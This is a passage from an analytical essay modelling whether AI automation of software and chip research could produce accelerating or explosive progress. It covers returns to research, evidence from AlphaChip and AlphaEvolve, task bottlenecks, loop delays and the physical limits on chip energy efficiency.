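In the worst case for the software loop, software progress depends only on the number of experiments, extra AI researchers add nothing, and experiments never get cheaper. Software progress then can't speed itself up. With r at 1, software improves only as fast as chips do, or 37% a year, about a third of today's pace. But the two-sector condition can still hold, because better software runs more chip researchers. With λ at 1, the exponents are φS = 1, βS = 1, φH = fH and βH = 0.2 − fH, so growth accelerates once AI does more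 than 10% of chip research, half the threshold for chips alone. The threshold is lower because each doubling of chip quality also doubles software, and the two together quadruple the number of AI chip researchers. A skeptic who rejects the software explosion because of compute bottlenecks therefore still needs a separate argument against the joint loop.

Algorithms may also need compute to be useful at all. The gap between 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold annual progress suggests that recent algorithmic improvements have mostly helped large models. Cunningham and colleagues model an extreme case in which AI capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. While A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing, and capability grows with the square of compute. Chips would then be much more important than the two-sector model implies. However, developers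 may have found algorithms that work at large scale because they expected to have more and more compute. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that improve small models.

### Are the loops strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the software loop in 2026 using Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into a single score. In past data, each doubling of effective training compute has added about 4.5 points. With r at 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes a doubling of research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 4.5 points make AI research twice as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

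Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI has recently added about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which is 9% per point over those 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of almost twelvefold. They think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, since it is self-reported. It also covers only the work people do, which is part of what research requires. But they expect the return per point to be rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

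Their calculation holds compute fixed and leaves separate software, hardware and data sectors to future work. Extending it with the two-sector condition gives a rough estimate of how much help the present software loop would need from chips. A return of 9% per point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. With a chip r of 5, chip research would make up the difference if the same 16 points of AI progress had raised effective chip research effort by about 24%. The required increase is 42% if the true gain in software research was twofold rather than fourfold, and 63% if the software gain was fourfold but the chip r is only 2.2.

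Nobody has published a comparable productivity estimate for chip research, so we don't know whether AI has passed these levels. They are much lower than a fourfold gain, but they apply to the whole research effort, including test equipment, not just the engineers. They also don't account for the time new chips take to reach data centres.

### Odds, scenarios and control

Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 75% chance that the software and chip technology loops together could sustain accelerating progress, again setting aside human obstacles, compared with 50% for software alone and 65% for chips alone. If the doubts about the two loops were independent, there would be about an 83% chance that at least one would work alone, and the two together could work even if neither did alone. The 75% estimate therefore implies that they think the doubts overlap heavily. Adding the chip production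 loop raises their estimate to about 90%.

They describe three scenarios that they find fairly plausible:

- In the **gradual** scenario, software and chip research aren't enough, and progress accelerates only once AI and robots also build the chips. It starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 because of the delays in building things, but eventually effective compute doubles within months or less.
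- In the **bumpy** scenario, software improves explosively but slows down after a gain of about a thousandfold. Acceleration resumes later through chip technology, and perhaps chip production, slowly at first and then extremely fast.
- In the **rapid** scenario, software improves at least a millionfold within months. The resulting AI shortens the delays in chip research and production so much that those loops take over before anyone notices a slowdown.

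The two-sector model fits the bumpy scenario best, because it shows how software gains made before a software explosion stalls can still speed up chip research. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency lets the same chips run a thousand times as many AI chip researchers. If AI could do all of chip research, progress in chips would speed up about 16-fold with λ at 0.4, but only twofold with λ at 0.1. If AI could do only 20% of it, the speed-up at λ = 0.4 would be 1.7-fold. Even after large software gains, whether the second bump comes soon after the first therefore depends on how much of chip research AI can do.

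The type of explosion also affects who controls it. A software explosion would favour whoever already owns the most AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, and one company could pull far ahead. Davidson and colleagues expect that if progress also needs better chips, firms and governments in the semiconductor supply chain would gain influence, including those in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. They could slow the loop by withholding tools or manufacturing capacity, but they wouldn't direct the AI. An explosion that also requires mines, power plants and new factories would spread power most widely, and could favour countries such as China and Saudi Arabia that are willing and able to expand their industry quickly.

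## How much of chip research can AI do, and does the rest hold it back?

AI does some chip design tasks well enough that Google has built the results into its own processors. There is much less evidence that it can do the rest of the work, and nobody has published a measurement of AI's share of all chip research. A new chip needs good results at every stage, so slow stages limit the gains from faster ones. Physical experiments are the hardest part to speed up. If AI could do unlimited thinking while laboratories and test factories stayed as they are, chip research would get perhaps two and a half to six times as much done, and progress would then stop accelerating.

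### From circuit to factory

Chip research covers very different kinds of work, and only some of it happens entirely on a computer.

| Part of chip research | What researchers do | Where they do it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic design | Write code that describes what each circuit computes | On a computer |
| Verification | Check that the circuits compute what they should | On a computer, plus tests of the first finished chips |
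| Layout | Decide where components and wires go | On a computer |
| Process development | Find the depositing, etching and heating steps that build better transistors | Partly in simulation, mostly on test wafers |
| Lithography | Improve the machines and light-sensitive coatings that print circuit patterns | Optical calculations on a computer, then printing trials |
| Materials | Look for better conductors, insulators and semiconductors | Predictions on a computer, then samples in a laboratory |

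Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate the thinking in this table later than software research, partly because the tasks are more varied. Automatic feedback is also harder to get, since hardware experiments have to happen in the physical world.

The speed of feedback probably matters most in the short run. A program can generate and score thousands of chip layouts overnight, but a process engineer has to run an etching recipe to find out whether it works. The best-documented uses of AI in chip research are all in design, where a computer can score the results.

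### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip handles one step of chip layout, called floorplanning, which is deciding where to put the large components, or macros, in a block of the chip. A block may contain a few hundred macros among hundreds of thousands or millions of tiny standard cells. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the system treats floorplanning like a board game, starting from a blank grid, placing one component at a time, and learning from a score for the finished layout. Google first trains it on blocks from earlier generations of its AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). The company says AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months.

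*That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), by AlphaChip developers Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, lists where Google has used it. The TPU design that went to manufacture in 2020 had 10 AlphaChip layouts, the 2021 design had 15 and the 2022 design had 25. Google also adopted seven for a general-purpose processor in 2024. According to Google figures in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*, AlphaChip's layouts needed 3.2% less wiring than human experts' in the 2020 chip and 6.2% less in the 2022 chip.

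Goldie and colleagues also describe a May 2020 trial on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts from AlphaChip, human experts and two commercial programs, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and the other 15 to 1, with 4 ties. It also produced the best layout more often than the human experts.

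*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), a study by outside researchers, compared AlphaChip with older methods on public designs and reached a much less favourable conclusion. Goldie and colleagues had objected that the original version skipped the preliminary training, used 26 processes to collect experience instead of Google's 512, and stopped training early on several blocks. They also objected that it tested designs for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing, whereas Google's were for below 7 nanometres. They compared this evaluation to judging AlphaGo, the system that beat human champions at Go, by a version that had never seen a game.

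The revised study addresses most of these objections. Cheng and colleagues started from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024, used 256 processes, doubled the recommended training time and added 7-nanometre designs. Their main comparison is with simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and accepts ones that make it worse less often as it runs.

One paper tested AlphaChip and other layout methods on three designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. By AlphaChip's own scoring formula, annealing produced the best layout in six of the nine cases and some version of AlphaChip did in the other three. Annealing also gave shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases. AlphaChip beat annealing on one measure of whether signals arrive in time, in six cases according to the paper's text and five according to its table. On the two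 larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases. A commercial program from Cadence, a design software firm, produced the shortest wires in eight of the nine cases.

AlphaChip also needed far more computing, using about 21,500 processor-hours on one of the larger designs, compared with 900 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's program. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, that is roughly $2,100 for AlphaChip and $36 for annealing. Both sums are small next to an engineer's salary, so layout quality matters more than cost.

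These results can be partly reconciled, since Google's evidence comes from its own designs, which outsiders can't inspect, and the critics' evidence comes from public ones. Both sides also have a stake in the dispute, since Kahng helped develop one of the older methods that Google claimed to beat. Google's use of AlphaChip in several generations of TPU is good evidence that the layouts are competitive, because a bad one would damage a multibillion-dollar project. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU team's trust.

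But production use doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives. Recent improvements in commercial software don't explain the critics' results either, because versions of Cadence's program from 2019 onwards gave similar layouts. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful published reproduction by outsiders. When Google announced the pre-trained release in 2024, critics again accused it of overstating the benefits, as Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar* reported.

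The dispute matters less for a takeoff model than for chip designers. Annealing and Cadence's program are also software, so if the critics are right, computers could already do this step before AlphaChip. The historical r includes whatever design software contributed, so it would then already reflect the gain.

The power savings are also small. On the three 7-nanometre designs, the best and worst methods differed in power consumption by about 1 to 5%. Even if a 5% saving translated fully into computation per dollar, it would equal less than two months of progress for chips improving 37% a year. Shorter design times could be worth more, but the time saved varies. Human experts needed less than 12 hours for each of the public layouts, whereas Google cites weeks or months.

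Automatic scoring also has limits, even in layout. AlphaChip optimises a quick estimate of quality, because computing the final result for every attempt would take too long. Cheng and colleagues compared this estimate with the final measurements for 30 layouts of the same design. The rank correlation, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and less than 0.1 for timing. Goldie and colleagues reply that an earlier version of this test found a positive but weak correlation. If the estimate is poor, finding high-scoring layouts faster doesn't necessarily lead to better chips.

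### Changing the circuit itself

AlphaEvolve, another Google system, works on circuits instead of layouts. It is a general coding agent that uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to choose among them. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports that the system improved the best known methods for 14 kinds of matrix multiplication, the operation AI chips spend most of their time on.

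Google DeepMind (2025) says that AlphaEvolve rewrote part of a matrix-multiplication circuit to remove unnecessary bits, even though engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily. The change went into an upcoming TPU after passing checks that the circuit still worked correctly. Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It also credited the agent with finding better cache replacement policies, the rules for what to discard when fast memory fills up, in two days instead of months.

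These are Google's own accounts of its successes, so they show that a coding agent can contribute to logic design but not how often it fails. AlphaChip required specialised training, whereas AlphaEvolve relies on general language models and can improve whenever they do. AI's contribution to chip design could therefore grow even if chip firms never built specialised AI of their own.

This kind of work depends on verification, which is much easier for some tasks than for others. When an agent rewrites an existing circuit, software can check that the new version always behaves the same way as the old one. A new circuit has no such reference, so someone has to specify what it should do, and an agent that writes both the circuit and its tests can build the same misunderstanding into each. The success with the TPU circuit is therefore weak evidence that language models can design a new processor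 and verify that it works.

Neither system contributes much to process development, lithography or materials. Google DeepMind believes that AlphaChip could eventually help at every stage "from computer architecture to manufacturing", but it has not demonstrated this for manufacturing.

### What would a measured share look like?

The quantity f measures what additional AI labour adds to research, not how many tasks AI does, so the number of AlphaChip layouts in a TPU is not an estimate of it.

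Suppose layout takes a tenth of the engineers' time on a project, and AI takes it over at almost no cost. The engineers then have 11% more time for everything else. Running ten times as many copies of the AI adds very little, because each block needs only one good layout. AI does 10% of the original work, but f is close to zero, and the feedback loop gets a one-time boost of 11%.

Research budgets might give a better estimate of f. A well-run firm would shift money between engineers and AI until an extra dollar spent on either bought the same amount of progress. At that point, under the usual assumptions about returns to scale, f equals AI's share of research spending. The 20% threshold for the chip loop would then be about $16 billion a year spent on AI, out of the roughly $80 billion that semiconductor firms spend on research. That would be in addition to what they already spend on design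 software. The comparison is rough, because firms take time to adjust and chip firms also use AI for other things, but their accounts could provide the data.

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who introduced the law of motion) gives a more general reason why one share isn't enough. His *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve provide some evidence about the first two for chip design. How much those two matter depends on the bottlenecks, which no experiment in chip research has measured.

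### When the slowest task sets the pace

Chip research tasks are complements. A circuit design is useless if no factory can make it, and a better manufacturing process is worth less if nobody designs chips for it. Charles Jones has long emphasised that complements create "weak links", tasks whose poor performance limits everything that depends on them.

The simple model in earlier sections leaves out weak links. It multiplies human and AI labour together, so each doubling of AI labour adds the same percentage gain, however scarce people become. A formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) doesn't assume this. Its elasticity, σ, measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. The CES formula reduces to the simple model when σ = 1, and the tasks are complements when σ is below 1.

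Let AI do a share f of the tasks, with A units of AI labour, while L people do the rest. If both groups spread themselves evenly over their tasks, AI's weight in effective labour is

w = f^(1/σ) · A^((σ−1)/σ) / [ f^(1/σ) · A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−f)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ) ]

The weight w replaces f in the acceleration condition, which for chips alone becomes 5·w > 1. If AI does half the tasks and σ is 0.5, then w = L / (A + L). When AI labour equals human labour, w is 0.5 and 5·w is 2.5, so progress accelerates. With a hundred times as much AI labour as human labour, w falls to about 0.01 and 5·w to about 0.05, far below 1.

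The next table shows how quickly AI's weight falls for different values of σ when AI does half the tasks. Davidson's simulation model uses a substitution parameter of −0.5, which corresponds to a σ of 0.67.

| σ | AI labour equal to human labour | 10 times human labour | 100 times | AI labour at which acceleration stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | Never |
| 0.9 | 50% | 44% | 37% | About 260,000 times human labour |
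| 0.67 | 50% | 24% | 9% | 16 times |
| 0.5 | 50% | 9% | 1% | 4 times |

The effect of the bottleneck therefore depends heavily on σ. It would hardly matter during a takeoff if σ were 0.9, but at 0.5 it would stop the acceleration after AI labour had doubled only twice. Nobody has estimated σ for chip research, so each modeller has to guess it.

A low weight means that adding more AI contributes little, not that AI contributes nothing. With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks automated, increasing AI labour from the same amount as human labour to 100 times that amount nearly doubles effective research labour. Unlimited AI labour would add only another 1%.

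### Can automation spread fast enough?

The calculation above holds AI's share of tasks at one half, but better AI would also take over more tasks. Davidson and colleagues (2026) conclude that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. The CES formula can be used to calculate the speed required.

Suppose AI labour is so plentiful that AI's tasks never hold anything up. With σ at 0.5, effective research labour is then

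L / (1 − f)²

If AI goes from doing half the tasks to doing three-quarters, the share left to people halves and effective labour quadruples. People then concentrate on half as many tasks, which doubles the labour on each, and having fewer slow tasks to hold back the total doubles effective labour again. Effective labour is proportional to the inverse of the share left to people, raised to the power 1/(1−σ), which is 2 here.

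With r at 5, keeping up the pace after each doubling of chip quality takes about 15% more effective labour. If the number of people is fixed, the extra labour has to come from automating more tasks. The table gives the minimum share of the *remaining* human tasks that AI must take over during each doubling of chip quality. If AI takes over more than that, progress accelerates.

| Returns to chip research (r) | σ = 0.67 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.25 |
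|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5% | 6.7% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 5.6% | 8.3% | 12.2% |
| 2.2 | 10.0% | 14.6% | 21.0% |

The required pace of automation is slow. With r at 5 and σ at 0.5, the reply to the bottleneck objection works even if AI starts with half the tasks and needs ten doublings of chip quality, a thousandfold improvement, to reach three-quarters. In Davidson's simulation, AI goes from half of all tasks to all of them over roughly eight doublings of effective training compute. If automation spreads through chip research at anything close to that pace, the reply works easily, even if tasks are strong complements.

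If AI could never do more than 95% of the tasks, then with σ at 0.5, effective labour could rise to at most 400 times human labour. That would speed up chip progress about elevenfold, even with λ at 0.4. After this one-off gain, effective labour would grow only as fast as the number of people doing the last 5%, and diminishing returns would slow progress again.

If AI can't do 5% of chip research, a 400-fold gain is still possible because people can switch tasks. Once AI takes over circuit verification, the verification engineers, unlike physical equipment, can retrain and work on whatever remains. The formula assumes that this happens immediately, which is optimistic, since a logic designer may need years to become a competent process engineer.

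### Experiments as a fixed input

AI can take over deciding what to etch on a test wafer, but the etching itself needs physical equipment. If the equipment is already busy, automating more of the work people do around it doesn't help much. This bottleneck is different from the limit on human labor, because automating more thinking doesn't remove it.

The size of the bottleneck depends on the share of the research budget, s, that goes to equipment, materials and other physical inputs. Davidson and colleagues assume that thinking has a 60% share, which leaves 40% for physical inputs. If those inputs stay fixed, unlimited thinking can raise research output by at most a factor of (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)). The physical shares of 10% and 60% below illustrate research that relies lightly and heavily on equipment.

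| Physical share of research inputs | Highest possible gain, σ = 0.5 | Highest possible gain, σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in a project done mostly on computers | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 40%, the assumption for chip research as a whole | 2.5-fold | 6.3-fold |
| 60%, as in a project built around test wafers | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |

With λ at 0.7, a 2.5-fold gain in research output makes chips improve 1.9 times as fast at first. Under the law of motion, growth would fall back to its old rate after roughly a hundredfold improvement, which would take about a quarter less time than on the old trend. So if the equipment budget stopped growing, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would bring that improvement only three or four years sooner.

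Progress would stop accelerating much earlier. With the same 60% share and an r of 5 for all inputs together, adding research labour keeps progress accelerating only until that labour has grown sixfold if σ is 0.5, or 36-fold if σ is 0.67. These limits rise to about 13-fold and 180-fold if better chips also make each AI researcher more capable, though this is the least certain of the adjustments to r.

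So the case for lasting acceleration depends on getting more out of the equipment. AI could choose experiments better, learn more from the measurements on each wafer, or replace some experiments with simulation. If thinking is so plentiful that only experiments limit research, each doubling of chip quality has to let researchers get 15% more useful results from the same equipment to keep chips improving at a steady rate. Over a thousandfold improvement in chips, that is a fourfold increase. If r is 2.2, the required increase is 37% per doubling, or about 23-fold in total.

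A factor of four doesn't look out of reach. Process engineers surely run many experiments that a better model of the physics would have shown to be pointless, and better chips make larger simulations practical. But simulations have to be calibrated against measurements, so they are least reliable where the process or the material is newest, which is also where the largest improvements are likely to come from. The gains also have a limit, since researchers can't learn more from an experiment than its measurements contain. Whether AI could raise the yield of experiments by a factor of 4 or 23 is perhaps the most important unknown in the argument, and the public record of AI in chip design provides almost no evidence about it.

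Firms could also buy more equipment. Research spending has grown by about 5% a year. If equipment kept growing at that rate, an r of 5 would let chips improve by about 25% a year in the long run, even if experiments were the only constraint. That is slower than the recent 37% a year, so the bottleneck would slow chip progress without halting it. For progress to keep accelerating, the stock of equipment would have to grow faster and faster. Building that equipment would take robots and factories, so the chip technology loop would then depend on the chip production loop.

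Design can improve more before it reaches this limit. A better arrangement of the same transistors needs no new process or refitted factory, and AI can already find some of these improvements. But rearranging transistors can only improve chips so much on a given process. The early gains from automated chip research would therefore probably come from design, and the later ones would depend increasingly on the test wafers.

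## How long would each round of the loop take, and where would it stop?

A round of the chip loop probably takes a year or two now, and longer when the improvement needs new machines or factories. If some minimum delay always remains, chip progress can outpace any exponential but can't reach infinity in finite time. Chip progress also has a ceiling, perhaps 200 times the energy efficiency of NVIDIA's H100 for chips of the current kind and perhaps a million times for more exotic ones.

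### Two early models

In Ord's retelling, Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI researchers improving their own chips reaches infinity after four years. The original model usually takes longer. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years through the work of at most a few thousand computer scientists. An AI workforce as large as the human one would cut the halving time to two years. After that, a fixed annual budget would keep adding AI researchers, and each dollar would buy more computing than the year before.

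How long Solomonoff's equations take to reach infinity depends on the budget. If the first year's spending buys AI researchers equal to the whole human community, the equations reach infinity after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Solomonoff's own example was the middle case, with $10 million a year spent on computers when 10,000 human-level machines cost $100 million.

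Ord's retelling also leaves out a source of delay by giving every AI researcher the faster chips at once. In Solomonoff's model, machines keep the speed they had when bought, so only new purchases benefit from better chips.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He thought the weakest assumption was that costs would keep falling exponentially, since that had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also thought that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the science, because its parts could share ideas more fully than people can. That would put λ above 1, whereas the law of motion used here caps it at 1.

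In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec modeled computers doing the research, so that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to computing speed. If each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, speed reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec considered this too optimistic because new ideas often replace old ones instead of adding to them. He found that speed still reaches infinity at a finite date if it grows only with the square of knowledge, but that growth is only exponential if speed is proportional to knowledge.

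Moravec's exponent is the returns to research, r, when λ is 1. Knowledge in his model is cumulative research, so V = W² means speed doubles twice each time cumulative research doubles. He therefore found, decades before the recent models, that r = 2 is enough for a runaway loop and r = 1 is not. The historical r for chips, about 5, corresponds to V = W⁵.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, put the boundary at an exponent of 1, above which speed eventually becomes infinite. If speed grows as dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n) from a starting value of 1, it becomes infinite at time n, which is one unit of time for an exponent of 2 and ten for an exponent of 1.1.

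### From a finished design to a working chip

None of these equations includes the time it takes to make a chip. The quickest improvement is a new design for an existing manufacturing process. Engineers finish and check the layout, then send it to the factory, a step called tape-out. The factory makes masks, the stencils that carry the circuit pattern, and begins printing. Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing can begin within weeks. But a silicon wafer goes through hundreds of steps before it carries finished chips, and the first chips may have a fault that forces engineers to revise the design and try again.

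A change to the manufacturing process takes longer, because engineers have to fit the new technology into working factories. Davidson and colleagues expect this to take months. The extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits are slower to improve, because ASML has to build the improved machine and the factory has to install it before any chip benefits. Ord gives the design of a successor to EUV lithography as an example of a feedback loop that takes decades. Building a new factory takes years.

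AI could improve chips fastest through design. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) reports estimates from interviews about chip design. An AI that only designed chips, but did so 100 times as fast as a human, might raise FLOP per dollar 1.5- to 4-fold in a year. A perfect GPU design might raise it 10- to 100-fold, or more.

At 37% a year, FLOP per dollar rises about 1.45-fold in a year without such an AI, so the first estimate implies that chips would improve between 1.1 and 3.7 times as fast as usual. (Forethought says 2 to 4 times, so it must assume slower normal progress at the low end.) If thinking 100 times as fast speeds up progress by only this much, λ is between 0.02 and 0.29. That range includes *GATE*'s 0.14 for money and Kannegieter's 0.1, and is well below the 0.7 in Davidson's simulation. The estimate is weak evidence about chip research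 as a whole, since the imagined AI only designs chips and has only a year, but it is one of the few that come from people who know the industry.

Davidson and colleagues don't think the slowest parts of chip research will set the pace of the loop, because they expect AI to speed up the quick parts first and the resulting progress to shorten the other delays. They also think the slowest work, such as basic materials science, contributes only a small part of chip progress. This is plausible for the early rounds. But design gains run out, after one or two orders of magnitude by the interviewees' estimates, and further progress then depends on new processes and machines. The average delay could therefore grow as the loop goes on, unless AI shortens the slow steps faster than the gains from the quick ones run out.

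### Old chips dilute new ones

Better chips add little computing power until factories have made a lot of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it would take about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. They base this on NVIDIA's revenue from AI chips, which has doubled about every 12 months. If that continues, each year's sales will roughly equal all previous sales combined.

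Suppose the world's installed chips provide 1 unit of computing power, and a year's production adds the same number of chips. Making the old design would bring the total to 2 units. A new design twice as good would bring it to 3, which is 1.5 times as much. Doubling chip quality would therefore let a developer with an average share of the world's chips run only 50% more AI researchers than it otherwise could.

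The table repeats this calculation for different growth rates, assuming that firms switch to the new design immediately and retire no chips.

| Annual growth of the stock with the old design | Gain in total computing after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold, Davidson's rate for expanding chip production | 1.20 times | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| 2-fold, Davidson and colleagues' estimate | 1.50 times | 1.75 | 1.88 |
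| 3.3-fold, the recent growth in AI chip supply | 1.70 times | 1.91 | 1.97 |

A boom in chip production therefore speeds up the chip technology loop, even if AI doesn't help build the factories. If investment slows and the stock grows only 25% a year, a better design takes more than three years to deliver half its benefit. The last row is slightly too optimistic, because some of the 3.3-fold growth came from better chips.

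A developer could avoid much of this delay by giving its newest chips to its AI chip researchers. Davidson and colleagues similarly point out that a developer could put more of its chips into its largest training run instead of waiting for its whole stock to double. But reallocation works only until chip research has all the best chips. After that, the AI workforce can grow only as fast as factories deliver new chips.

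### Why a minimum delay rules out infinity

Ord calls the time that one round of a feedback loop takes its "generation time". His August 2026 paper shows that whether growth can diverge depends more on the generation time than on the size of each improvement.

If every round takes at least six months, the loop can complete at most eight rounds in four years. Each round improves chips by a finite amount, so chip quality is still finite after four years, or at any other date. Growth can still eventually outpace any exponential. If quality starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level, the first five rounds bring it to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million.

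To reach infinity at a finite date, the loop has to complete infinitely many rounds before then, so the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total. Suppose the first round takes two years. If the second takes half as long, the third a third as long, and so on, ten rounds take 5.9 years, a thousand take 15, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the second instead takes a quarter as long, the third a ninth, and so on, all the rounds together take 3.3 years.

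Ord proves that growth diverges exactly when the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the improvements have an infinite one. If the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, growth doesn't diverge, however large the improvements are. But if it takes 1/n^1.01 as long, growth diverges even when each improvement is smaller than the last, provided the improvements still have an infinite sum.

In Ord's version, Solomonoff's loop passes this test because faster chips halve the time each round takes. Real generation times are unlikely to approach zero, because AI researchers can think faster on better chips but a wafer still has to go through the factory. Davidson and colleagues are open to very short delays, and point out that fruit flies, which have small brains, can double in number within days. But even if a factory could make chips in a day, each round would still take at least that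 long.

In models built on differential equations, including the law of motion, every tiny improvement in chips immediately enlarges the research workforce, which immediately produces the next improvement. Because this feedback is instant, growth becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r is above 1. With a fixed delay, growth still accelerates when r is above 1, but there is no date on which it becomes infinite.

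A delay also makes the early years much slower. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not published forecasts. In both versions, AI does all the research, λ is 1, β is 0.2, and chips initially improve 37% a year. In the delayed version, the AI workforce depends on the chips that existed a year earlier, and it stays at its starting size for the first year.

| Improvement in chips after | Steady 37% a year | Law of motion, no delay | Law of motion, one-year delay |
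|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 2 years | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 years | 3.0 | 15 | 3.6 |
| 4 years | 4.4 | Infinite since year 3.4 | 7.5 |
| 5 years | 6.4 | – | 24 |
| 6 years | 9.2 | – | 195 |

For two years, the delayed loop looks the same as ordinary progress. The continuous formula is accurate only while each chip doubling takes much longer than a round of the loop. With these parameters, the formula's second doubling takes 10 months, less than the assumed delay.

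Ord also warns against using doubling times to judge whether growth will diverge. Doubling times can shrink towards zero while every round still takes a year, because each round achieves more. If growth were 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third, the continuous models would suggest that it will diverge. But if growth kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would be faster than exponential and never diverge.

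Ord thinks an explosion might go through several phases. AI would first shorten the generation time, and growth would accelerate. Once the generation time reached its minimum, growth would continue at a fast but steady rate until the technology approached its ceiling. For example, if every round eventually took six months and doubled chip quality, chips would improve fourfold a year, which is 200-fold in just under four years and a millionfold in ten.

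### How good can current chips get?

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* argues that transistors will probably stop shrinking by the time their key dimensions reach about 0.7 nanometres. Energy may become the more important limit before then, because every operation uses some electricity and turns it into heat.

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the minimum energy per operation for CMOS chips, the basic kind made today. It adds the energy needed to switch transistors, at 30 to 3,000 switches per operation on 4-bit numbers, to the energy needed to charge the wires that connect them. The wiring energy depends on the length of the wires and the square of the voltage. The estimate leaves out leakage, the current that escapes when nothing is switching, because it should stay small with modern transistors.

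Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy cost rises with the square of the number of bits, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit operations. The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement, or about 2.3 orders of magnitude. They give a range of 50- to 1,000-fold.

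Chipmakers have already used some of that room. The H100 dates from 2022, and Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that energy efficiency doubles about every two years. If that trend has held, leading chips in 2026 are nearly four times as efficient as the H100 and have room for about another 50-fold improvement. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, human researchers alone would reach the ceiling within about 12 years.

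But H measures computation per dollar, and energy is only part of the price. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free, the total cost would fall 11-fold. Combining that with a 207-fold gain in energy efficiency would multiply FLOP per dollar by about 2,200. The final limit would depend on the price of electricity. *GATE*'s ceiling is higher, at about 10,000-fold after correcting its number formats, mostly because its figures imply a price below 2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

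Even with perfect CMOS chips, much of the progress toward AGI would have to come from software. Ho and colleagues calculate that the world's entire energy supply for a year would power about 10^35 16-bit operations on such chips. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI with 2020 methods would take 10^36, about ten times as many.

Ho and colleagues' ceiling excludes analogue computing, light-based connections, chips that compute inside their memory, and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. Some of these might raise the ceiling, but they would need the slowest kind of research, with new materials, new machines and probably new factories.

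### Landauer's limit and reversible computing

Thermodynamics sets a more basic limit. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release heat equal to at least Boltzmann's constant times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

Ordinary chips erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three pairs, and nobody can tell which from the output. The gate has lost information, so it must release heat.

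Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses Landauer's principle to estimate a ceiling on chip efficiency. The principle allows at most about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and keeping an 8-bit answer erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for the intermediate steps. This gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's figure of about 10^13. Forethought rounds this gap down to 6 orders of magnitude.

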